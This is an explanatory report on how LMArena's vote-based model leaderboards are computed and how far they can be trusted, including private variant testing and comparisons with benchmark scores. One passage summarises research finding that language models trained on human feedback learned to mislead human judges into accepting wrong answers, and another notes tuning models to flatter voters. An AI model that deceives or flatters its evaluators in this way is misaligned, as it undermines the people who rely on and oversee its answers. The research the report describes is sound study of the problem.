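LMSYS first calculated confidence intervals for the Bradley–Terry scores with the bootstrap. This method draws votes at random from the data, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then fits the scores again. The spread of the scores over many repetitions shows their uncertainty. Chiang and colleagues chose a faster method called the sandwich estimator. The simplest formula for standard errors assumes that the Bradley–Terry model gives the right win rate for every pair. The sandwich estimator instead uses the differences between the actual votes and the model's predictions, so in large samples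 it remains valid even if the model is only an approximation. In simulations, the intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should.

Since November 2025, LMArena has given each model a unique rank by score and a rank spread based on the intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole intervals lie above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Chiang and colleagues had reported only the best possible rank, so several models could share first place.

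LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives scores and intervals for ten models, based on a public dataset of about 140,000 votes. The table shows the top four, with rank spreads calculated among all ten.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118–1,131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082–1,114 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078–1,108 | 3 | 2–8 |
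| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073–1,086 | 4 | 2–9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first here, but o3 could rank anywhere from second to ninth. These ranges are cautious because they combine the worst case for one model with the best case for all the others.

### Choosing pairs and weighting votes

If the site drew all pairs equally often, it would spend many votes on pairs whose results it could already predict well. Chiang and colleagues instead show a pair more often when another vote would do more to narrow the interval for its win rate. The chance of showing a pair is proportional to

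√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and V measures how noisy they are. If two pairs are equally noisy, one with 100 votes appears about eight times as often as one with 400.

How many votes this rule saves depends on what is being estimated. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, estimating the win rates of all pairs to a set precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random pairs. Estimating the Bradley–Terry scores took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200, only about 5% fewer. This is probably because the scores already use indirect comparisons, so a vote on almost any pair also provides information about other pairs.

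Showing voters some pairs more often than others can also distort the scores if the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit perfectly. In the example where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the votes, A leads C by 94 points when every pair has 100 votes. If A and C had 900 votes and the other pairs still had 100 each, with the same 60% win rates, the fit would follow the A–C result more closely and the lead would fall to 74 points.

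Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair. If the site shows one pair nine times as often as another, each vote on the first pair gets a ninth of the weight. The lead then stays at 94 points. But votes on rarely shown pairs count for more, so a few lucky results can have a larger effect.

The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of four rating systems on two sets of votes, in which researchers checked the rankings against held-out votes. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every language model had a similar number of comparisons, and otherwise could overrate newer ones. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, gave the most consistent results. The researchers still consider Bradley–Terry a good choice for large,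 balanced datasets because it has no settings to tune. Readers can guard against overrating by checking the interval around the rating of any new model near the top.

Arena-Rank is the open-source program that calculates the leaderboards. It includes weights meant to treat models with few battles fairly, and calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of by bootstrap. It is more than 30 times faster than the code it replaced. Anyone can run it on Arena's published votes and change the method, for instance by removing a group of voters. But Arena releases only part of its data, so outsiders can't use the program to check the full leaderboard.

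### Allowing for other influences on a vote

The Bradley–Terry model can include influences other than the models themselves. In sport, a common one is home advantage. The general form is

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …,

where each x describes a feature of that comparison and each c is a coefficient that the fit estimates together with the scores. For home advantage, x is 1 when A plays at home and −1 when B does. A team that played mostly at home then gets less credit for its wins.

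LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which uses the same form. Its features are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The gap between two models' scores then predicts the vote when their answers are similar in style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival voting platform that also adjusts for the time each answer takes to load.

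Arena added two more features in May 2026, when it began to count votes from a new source. Besides battles, the site offers direct chats, in which visitors choose a model by name. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models since March 2026. Arena began counting votes from these battles on 12 May and planned to add the earlier ones over the following month.

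The new votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the model that answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a feature for each bias to the rankings for text, images, web search and documents.

Suppose being on the left adds 0.1 to a model's log-odds of winning. Two equal models would then split the votes 52.5% to 47.5% in favor of the one on the left, and the formula's position term would account for the difference. If the site places models at random, each is on the left about half the time, so this bias would mostly cancel out even without a correction.

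The advantage a model gets when its own developer's models wrote the earlier turns doesn't cancel out, because visitors choose which models to chat with. Suppose the advantage is 0.2, or about 35 points, and half of all direct chats start with one popular developer's models. That developer's models would get the advantage in about half of their direct battles, while a little-known developer's models would almost never get it. The fit can estimate this advantage by comparing how the same models do with and without earlier turns from their own developer.

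It is less clear whether to remove all of this advantage. A new answer may look better only because it matches the style of the earlier turns, which has little to do with quality. But visitors may also have chosen the developer because they like its models' answers, in which case part of the advantage is a real preference. A single coefficient can't separate these two causes, and it assumes the advantage is equally large for every developer.

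The corrections don't account for every difference in the new votes. Direct battles contain more long queries, hard prompts and coding, so including them shifts the mix of prompts behind every score. Arena also drops a direct battle if the visitor skips the vote, so these battles never produce ties. Since ties count as half-wins and pull scores together, adding votes without ties could widen some gaps even if people's preferences stayed the same.

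## How far can a vote-based ranking be trusted?

Arena's scores can mislead even when every voter is honest. One score per model may not describe people's choices well, a narrow lead can depend on a handful of votes, and developers can test many versions of a model before publishing one. Some of these problems barely change the ranking, but others can move a model several places.

### Near-copies and the Bradley–Terry formula

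Bradley–Terry scores predict how often one model will beat another from their results against other models. We can check that prediction against the pair's direct votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. For example, results against the same opponents predict that the large version of Llama 3 (70B) should win 60.3% of its direct votes against the small one (8B), not counting ties. It won 64.7% of 7,797 votes. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of 105 points instead of the predicted 73.

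To find out whether related models generally behave this way, the researchers added a multiplier, k, to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k(θ_A − θ_B).

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related pair:

| Relation between the two models | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
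| Other models from one developer | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

Choice theorists have long expected a small difference in quality to decide more votes when the options are otherwise similar. In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu gave the example of choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music. Most listeners will pick the better recording, because little else separates the two. If the recordings are of different pieces, taste matters more, and a slightly better recording wins less reliably. Two versions of a language model are like two recordings of one piece. Their answers share most of their strengths and quirks, so the vote depends on the few details that differ.

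In statistical terms, an answer's appeal is the model's score plus a random part that depends on the prompt and the voter. When two models' random parts have a correlation of ρ, some of the randomness cancels out in the comparison, and the same gap in scores has 1/√(1 − ρ) times the effect. A correlation of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 1.41. The estimate of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47, assuming that unrelated models' random parts are uncorrelated.

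The text of the answers partly supports this explanation. In a newer set of 135,634 votes, from 2025, the votes were more decisive between models that worded their answers similarly. Once the formula included similarity of wording, knowing which models were related barely helped to predict the votes. In an earlier set from 2024, however, family relationships still helped. Bakshi and colleagues also can't rule out that the effect comes from differences between voters, since some may like a whole family of models while others dislike it.

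The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted, because ties are more common between related models. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. When ties count as half a win for each side, as they do on Arena, the three multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The sample of related models is also small, with 17 pairs of versions and 49 pairs of sizes.

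Correcting for the effect hardly changes the leaderboard. The corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original, no model moved more than three places, and the largest change in score was 8 points. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, so votes on related models have little influence on the overall fit.

The error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that a win rate predicted from votes against other opponents is off by about 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many votes are collected. About 260 direct votes between the two versions give an error of 3 points, so roughly 400 would be enough to estimate the win rate more accurately than the leaderboard scores do.

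### Voters who want different things

The Bradley–Terry model also treats all votes as if they came from one typical voter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can hide disagreement between voters, using an example of six models, A to F. Suppose 60% of voters rank them from A down to F and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Each model then beats every model below it in 60% of votes, so the Bradley–Terry ranking runs from A to F. The top three models in that ranking are the smaller group's three least favourite.

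In a second population, everyone's favourite is A, B or C, and F is everyone's fourth choice. The top three would suit these voters well. Yet the researchers chose the voters' rankings so that every pair of models gets the same 60–40 result as in the first population. If we keep only the totals for each pair, we can't tell the two populations apart, however many votes we collect.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A list of the top k models passes if at most 1/k of voters prefer any single model outside the list to everything on it. In the first population, the list of the top three fails because 40% of voters prefer F to all three models, and the limit is one third.

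In a simulation based on 20 leading models in a public Arena dataset, voters' tastes clustered around the rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. When voters stayed close to their cluster's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed the test. When tastes within clusters varied more, only the top five failed, and when they varied most, every list passed. Two alternative ranking methods passed at every level of variation.

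This is weaker evidence than a test on real voters would be. Dividing the votes among 20 kinds of prompt makes each ranking noisier, which probably exaggerates the differences between clusters. Real people also type more than one kind of prompt. The alternative methods also require choosing a series of comparisons for each voter, which is a practical drawback because Arena had fewer than three votes per person in early 2024.

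In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages. They favour a small portfolio of rankings over a single global one. Arena partly provides this through separate rankings for different kinds of prompt, but these can't help when two people type the same prompt and want different answers.

### When two votes decide first place

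In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) moved one preview version of GPT-4 ahead of another into first place. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

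Upsets have the most influence on a score, much as a miss on an easy item does in item response theory. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.1 and a loss pulls it down by 0.9. Huang and colleagues used a formula of this kind to estimate the effect of every vote, removed the most influential ones, and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

Even an upset has a tiny effect on a model's score when the model has thousands of votes. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, each providing about 0.2 units of information. Removing one loss that it had a 90% chance of winning raises its log-odds by 0.9/1,000, or about 0.16 points on Arena's scale. Removing two raises its score by about 0.3 points. The standard error of the score would be about 5.5 points, so a lead that two votes can erase is too small to be meaningful.

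The researchers also removed votes at random:

| Dataset | Votes | Fewest removals found that change the leader | Same leader after removing a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 77% of trials |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | 100% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 100% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 100% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 100% |

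Removing a random 1% of the votes shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. If such removals reverse the order in 23% of trials, the original gap was only about 0.07 standard errors. So the random removals also suggest that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied.

But a small percentage in the third column doesn't always mean a tie. Suppose two models have 10,000 votes each, and one leads by about 11 points, just enough to be statistically significant. Removing roughly 140 well-chosen votes would reverse the order. With 40,000 votes each, reversing an equally significant lead would take about 275 removals, only twice as many for four times the votes. The share of votes needed will therefore be small on any large leaderboard, even for leads that are unlikely to be due to chance.

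Rankings based on confidence intervals are also sensitive to the removal of a few votes. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes was enough to add another model to the group tied for first place. Confidence intervals account for random variation in the votes, not for the deliberate removal of the most influential ones. This sensitivity does not show whether the removed votes were mistakes. A strong language model judged the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena to be atypical, but they may still reflect the voters' real preferences.

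Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, so its top two are less likely to be nearly equal.

### Adding votes, reversing votes and removing models

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to other changes. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of the same size, removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine was enough to change the leader. The earlier study needed only two removals. These searches find a set of votes that changes the leader, but not always the smallest one.

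Reversing a vote can have twice the effect of removing it. If two models are evenly matched, removing a win lowers the difference between the winner's actual and expected wins by 0.5, while turning it into a loss lowers that difference by 1. Changing the top-ranked model took 92 removals or 46 reversals on MT-bench, and 50 removals or 25 reversals on Vision Arena.

The ranking as a whole changed little. Thirty carefully chosen reversals lowered Kendall's τ with the original ranking of 64 models to about 0.985, so about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. Random changes had almost no effect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried to lift a model so far above its neighbour that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Where this was possible within their limit of 5% of the votes, it took on average 13 times as many changes as swapping the two.

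Removing a model and all its votes can be more disruptive. When the researchers removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed places, by up to ten positions. Arena said in August 2025 that it keeps using retired models' votes to estimate the other models' scores, even when the retired models no longer appear in the table. If it deleted those votes, shifts like these would be a serious problem.

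Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk, and several research groups have found that organised dishonest voting could shift a model's rank.

### The best of many tries

Developers can raise their models' scores without manipulating votes. Before releasing a model, they can enter several variants on Arena under false names and release the one with the highest score. Even if all the variants are equally good, some will score higher by chance, and the developer will tend to pick one of those.

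The expected size of this advantage can be calculated from the normal distribution. The last column uses a standard error of 6 points, which is about right for a model with 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength.

| Number of equally good variants | How far the best score is too high, on average | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 |
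| 27 | 2.00 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 |

The advantage grows slowly with the number of variants. Going from 10 to 50 adds only about 4 points. But only 34 points separated first place from 15th on the November 2026 leaderboard, so 12 points could be worth about five places.

In practice the variants are not equally good, so part of the gain is real. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds a standard error of 6 points. The best observed score will be about 18 points above the variants' average. About 13 of those points reflect a better model, at least by the standards of Arena's voters, and the other 5 are luck, which more votes will remove.

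### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made private testing on Arena a public controversy. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than models from larger companies.

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Models can be wrong about their own origin, so these counts are approximate. Singh and colleagues also point out that nothing guaranteed that a model on the leaderboard was the same as the public one. In the best-known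 case, Llama 4 Maverick, Meta had entered an experimental version that differed from the one it released.

Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, entered to test how much a second try could help, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. A developer can still exploit that chance variation, since picking the better of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average.

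They also entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real.

The largest figure in the dispute comes from a simulation, and it deserves little weight. The paper puts the gain from private testing at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. For the best of ten variants to score 100 points above average, the scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points, about ten times what luck alone would produce with 3,000 votes.

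Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the prompts on Arena and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This was partly because Arena sampled some companies' models more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, ever exceeded 3.3%.

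Arena prompts are useful for training because some of them recur. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
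|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on prompts like Arena's without improving general knowledge. We can't infer from this how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard, where people vote and competitors may also train on such data. But it is good evidence that access to the prompts is valuable.

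### Retired models

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. The share was fairly similar for proprietary models (80%) and open ones (88–89%).

Retiring models can distort scores if the mix of prompts changes. In one of the study's simulations, Model B beats Model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If D is retired before the second kind becomes common, B's score includes its early wins over D but not the losses that would have followed. The ranking then differs from the one produced when no models are retired.

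The researchers also warn that retiring too many models could split the leaderboard into groups that no votes connect. They demonstrate this with simulated data but don't show that it has happened on Arena.

### How much of the criticism survives Arena's reply?

Arena's operator, LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would raise the best score by about 11 points, not 100, and that the effect would shrink to zero as new votes came in. The 11-point estimate is close to the 13 points in the table above, and most of the difference could be because ties make the results less noisy than the table assumes.

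How quickly the advantage shrinks depends on whether the old votes still count. If they do, an 11-point advantage from 3,000 votes falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes, 5.5 after 3,000, and about 1 after 27,000. The bias eventually disappears, but a new model gets most of its publicity in the first few days.

LMArena added that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. These points are reasonable, but the variant that does best on Arena may not be the best for other purposes. A developer with 27 tries can also tailor a model to Arena's voters more closely than a developer with one try, and collecting more votes can't correct for that.

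The two sides also disagreed about access. LMArena said that all developers could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that larger companies simply had more models to test, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. It added that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. If only some developers knew they could do this, they had an unfair advantage even if the option was open to everyone.

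The dispute over data shares was partly a misunderstanding. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the true share was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model but not everything used to make it, brings the total to 38.5%. By either side's numbers, proprietary models received about 60% of the data.

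LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Uneven sampling doesn't have to bias the scores, because LMArena can give less weight to votes on common pairs of models. But sampling this way does give the most popular models narrower confidence intervals and their developers more prompts.

The strongest criticisms are therefore those about undisclosed selection and unequal access to data. The evidence does not support the claim of a 100-point gain, and the claims about retired models remain mostly theoretical.

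### What Arena has changed

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release, and the mark stays until the model has collected enough new votes. Arena had originally promised this only for models whose developers had tested more than ten variants at once. In its first reply, it had set the threshold at 2,000 new votes, which would leave more than half of an 11-point advantage in place. The rules no longer give a fixed number.

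Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current listing policy. The leaderboard includes only models that the public can use, and a developer must keep a listed model available for at least 30 days. A developer can publish a score up to two weeks before the full release, but only after confirming in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. This rule directly addresses the problem with Llama 4.

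Once Arena begins testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models.

Developers can still test several unreleased variants on Arena, receive the results privately, and choose which to withdraw. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena set a fixed limit on the number of variants and publish the scores of abandoned ones, but it does neither. It also still shares conversations from private tests with the developers.

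In July 2025, Arena also strengthened a filter that limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. It revised its vote weights too, which widened the confidence intervals.

In September 2025 Arena added a filter for people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to remove votes that seem arbitrary. Arbitrary votes mostly bring scores closer together. If one voter in ten chose at random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 59%, and a 70-point lead would shrink to 63 points. The order would usually stay the same unless these voters saw some models much more often than others. Arena doesn't explain in its changelog how the filter distinguishes careless voters from those with unusual tastes.

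The simplest remedy for selection would be to score each model only on votes cast after its release. Those votes played no part in the developer's choice, so the lucky part of the advantage would disappear at once, though the confidence interval would be wider in the first days. Arena can do this. In July 2026, without giving a reason, it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards, although the model had joined them in June.

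## Do voters prefer the models that score best on tests?

Voters broadly prefer the models that score best on tests, but the two kinds of ranking differ a good deal on the best models. In late November 2026, voters on Arena's text ranking put Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth. Fable 5.2 had set the record on the ECI two weeks earlier, and Epoch AI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it.

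### The leaders in November 2026

The Arena results below cover 23–29 November and come mostly from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column shows scores on the second version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, from ARC Prize's *Results* (2026).

| Model | Text place | Text score | Web development place | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st | 1,527 ± 10 | 4th | 94.2% |
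| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd | 1,520 ± 5 | below 10th | 91.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th | 1,502 ± 8 | 1st | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 17th | 1,490 | 14th | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not in the top 15 | – | 7th | 95.8% |

Fable 5.2's exact place on the text list means little. A week earlier it was seventh with 1,503, according to IT之家, and five Claude models now have scores between 1,501 and 1,504. Carbon's 25-point lead over it is probably real, since it is about twice the combined margin of error, but it is small. Carbon would win only 54% of the votes between them.

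More surprisingly, voters rate Fable 5.2 no higher than Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174, compared with about 156 for Opus 4.6 in an Epoch AI table that runs to June 2026. On WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks, that difference corresponds to expected scores of about 91% for Fable 5.2 and 69% for Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's models do worse with voters. None of them is in the top 15 of Arena's text ranking of 22 November. GPT-6 Astra joined the ranking in September, so its score is at most 1,493. GPT-6.2 Astra may also rank below the top 15, or it may not yet have had enough votes to appear.

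Reasoning settings complicate these comparisons. Many models can be set to do more or less reasoning before they answer, and Arena treats each setting as a separate competitor. Its text list includes Fable 5.2 on "Max" and Carbon on "High". Epoch AI gives each model one ECI, so its table lists the same value for GPT-5.5 on the low setting as on the highest.

Arena's labels can also change. IT之家 describes Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) as a new entry in the last week of November, but Arena probably corrected the label on the earlier Neon (High). The two scores were within a point of each other, and the vote count had risen only from 5,555 to 5,611.

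### How closely do votes follow the ECI?

The next table shows 34 models released since January 2025 that have both an ECI in Epoch AI's table and a known place on Arena's text list. If Arena lists several versions of a model, the table gives the place of the one that reasons most. The place for Claude Opus 4.8 is from the following week. The two measures use separate data, because Epoch AI leaves out vote-based ratings, which don't fit its scale from 0 to 1.

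| Model | ECI | Arena place | Model | ECI | Arena place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 | 6 | GLM-5 | 146.50 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.27 | 30 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.17 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.31 | 10 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.08 | 123 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.55 | 7 | GPT-5 mini | 145.83 | 187 |
| Muse Spark | 154.57 | 20 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.95 | 173 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.75 | 108 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.34 | 86 |
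| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | 24 | Qwen3-Max | 144.24 | 134 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150.71 | 50 | GLM-4.7 | 143.84 | 104 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 113 | Claude Opus 4 | 143.10 | 128 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.84 | 79 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.83 | 189 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 149.78 | 68 | o3-mini | 141.40 | 215 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.62 | 47 | Grok 3 mini | 141.05 | 213 |
| o3 | 147.10 | 119 | GLM-4.6 | 140.96 | 132 |
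| Grok 4 | 147.10 | 160 | GPT-5 nano | 140.85 | 247 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.85 | 76 | gpt-oss-120b | 140.55 | 227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.64 | 135 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140.31 | 161 |
| o4-mini | 146.53 | 185 | GPT-4.1 | 137.52 | 152 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.81, but it falls to 0.46 among the 19 models with an ECI between 143 and 151. Correlations usually weaken when the models are more alike, because errors in both measures are then larger relative to the differences between models. Still, a two-point lead in ECI is a weak predictor of which of two models voters will prefer.

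The sample leaves out some strong models whose Arena ranks are unknown. GPT-5.5, for example, has an ECI of 158.6 but is not in Arena's top 15, so including it would probably lower the correlation a little.

The disagreements vary by developer. All nine OpenAI models in the table that reason before answering rank lower among the 34 by votes than by ECI. GPT-5.2 is sixth by ECI and 16th by votes. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, is last by ECI but 24th by votes. Google's four models rank as high or higher by votes, and Anthropic's nine rank about two places higher on average. Random errors alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

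### What voters reward

Reasoning seems to help models less with voters than on tests. At least 20 models appear on Arena's text list in two versions, one of which reasons more before answering. The version that reasons more ranks higher in 12 of the 20 pairs. This is true of all eight Claude pairs but only four of the 12 pairs from other developers. For example, Qwen3-Next-80B ranks 174th without extended reasoning and 208th with it.

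Developers sometimes train the two versions differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra reasoning. But extra reasoning usually helps a lot on mathematics and programming tests, so the mixed results suggest that many Arena prompts don't need it. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the High setting scores only 7 points more than the entry without a reasoning label, which corresponds to 51% of the votes between them.

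Voters also tend to prefer longer answers. In the original 2024 fit of style control, the coefficient for length was about 0.25 per standard deviation. If two models were otherwise equal, the one whose answers were one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the votes, a lead of about 43 rating points. The coefficients for headings, lists and bold text were each about 0.03 or less, or roughly 5 rating points at most.

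Controlling for style changed the order at the top of LMSYS's ranking for hard prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with a version of ChatGPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third.

Whether the adjusted ranking is fairer depends on why voters chose the longer answers. The adjustment uses a single coefficient for length, so it treats padding the same as a useful example or a step that the shorter answer left out. It can therefore remove credit that a model earned as well as an advantage it didn't deserve.

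Style control also doesn't adjust for many things that can influence a vote, such as flattery, humour and a confident tone. A developer can still tune a model to please voters in these ways, which is part of why the Llama 4 episode caused concern. LMArena made style control the default in 2025, so length and formatting probably don't explain most of the remaining disagreement between its rankings and the ECI.

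### Do voters notice mistakes?

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues compared Arena's votes with experts' judgements. They sampled battles between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models, then asked graduate students to check the facts and choose the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. The crowd agreed with individual experts 72% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% of the time in one set of battles and 90% in the other.

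These agreement rates are less impressive than they seem, because one model in each pair was clearly stronger. If two people each preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 80% of battles and chose independently, they would still agree 68% of the time. Agreement on pairs of similar models, where the ranking is most in doubt, could be much lower.

Chiang and colleagues thought that most of the disagreement between experts came from prompts with no single right answer. Crowd voters agreed with experts about 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and the researchers attributed this gap mainly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

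Later work suggests that people can become worse at noticing errors as models learn to please them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether models' answers were correct. Training the models on human feedback did not make them better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often. The rate rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming tasks.

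Arena's voters can also mistake signs of reliability for reliability itself. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues found that voters preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

Like arbitrary votes, errors that voters miss don't always change a ranking. They change the order when one model makes more mistakes than another, or when its fluent writing makes its mistakes harder to notice.

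### Harder prompts and working products

Arena Expert keeps only the 5.5% of prompts that look most like difficult questions from experts, with the aim of getting more informative votes. Someone who can write such a question is more likely to understand the answer, although Arena doesn't test the voters. Using fewer votes also makes the ratings less precise. If these prompts account for 5.5% of a model's votes, its confidence interval becomes about four times as wide, so Carbon's margin of error would grow from 10 points to more than 40.

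The web development ranking, in which voters compare websites built by the models, is closer to the ECI's order than the text ranking is. Fable 5.2 is first with 1,822 points, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are sixth and seventh. The scores are also further apart. First place is 185 points above 30th and would win 74% of the votes between them, while on the text ranking first place is 45 points above 30th and would win 56%.

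This is some evidence that Arena's voters can recognise a capable model. When they can click on a button and see whether it works, they show much stronger preferences. But the voters on the two lists may be different people, and they may judge a website partly by its looks.

Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, relies less on votes. It ranks models by what happens when people use them as agents, for example to write and run programs. Arena records whether users download the files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt, and how well the model follows corrections.

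Fable 5.2 led the agent ranking in late November with a net improvement score of 27.4% ± 3, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 19.1% ± 2.1. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were sixth and seventh. The Google models that led the text ranking did less well on a related agent index, where Carbon was fourth and Argon 11th (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*).

Behaviour may be no better a guide than votes. A person may download a file before discovering that it is wrong. The scores also depend on how Arena interprets each action. Until 30 September, Arena measured how well a model follows directions only by whether it fixed a mistake after being corrected. A model got no credit for being right the first time, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to pass. Arena now judges every turn it can.

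In October, Arena found a similar flaw in its measure of command-line errors, which covered only sessions where something had gone wrong. It now counts errors per command and uses a language model to decide which failures were the agent's fault. This changed many models' scores on the measure.

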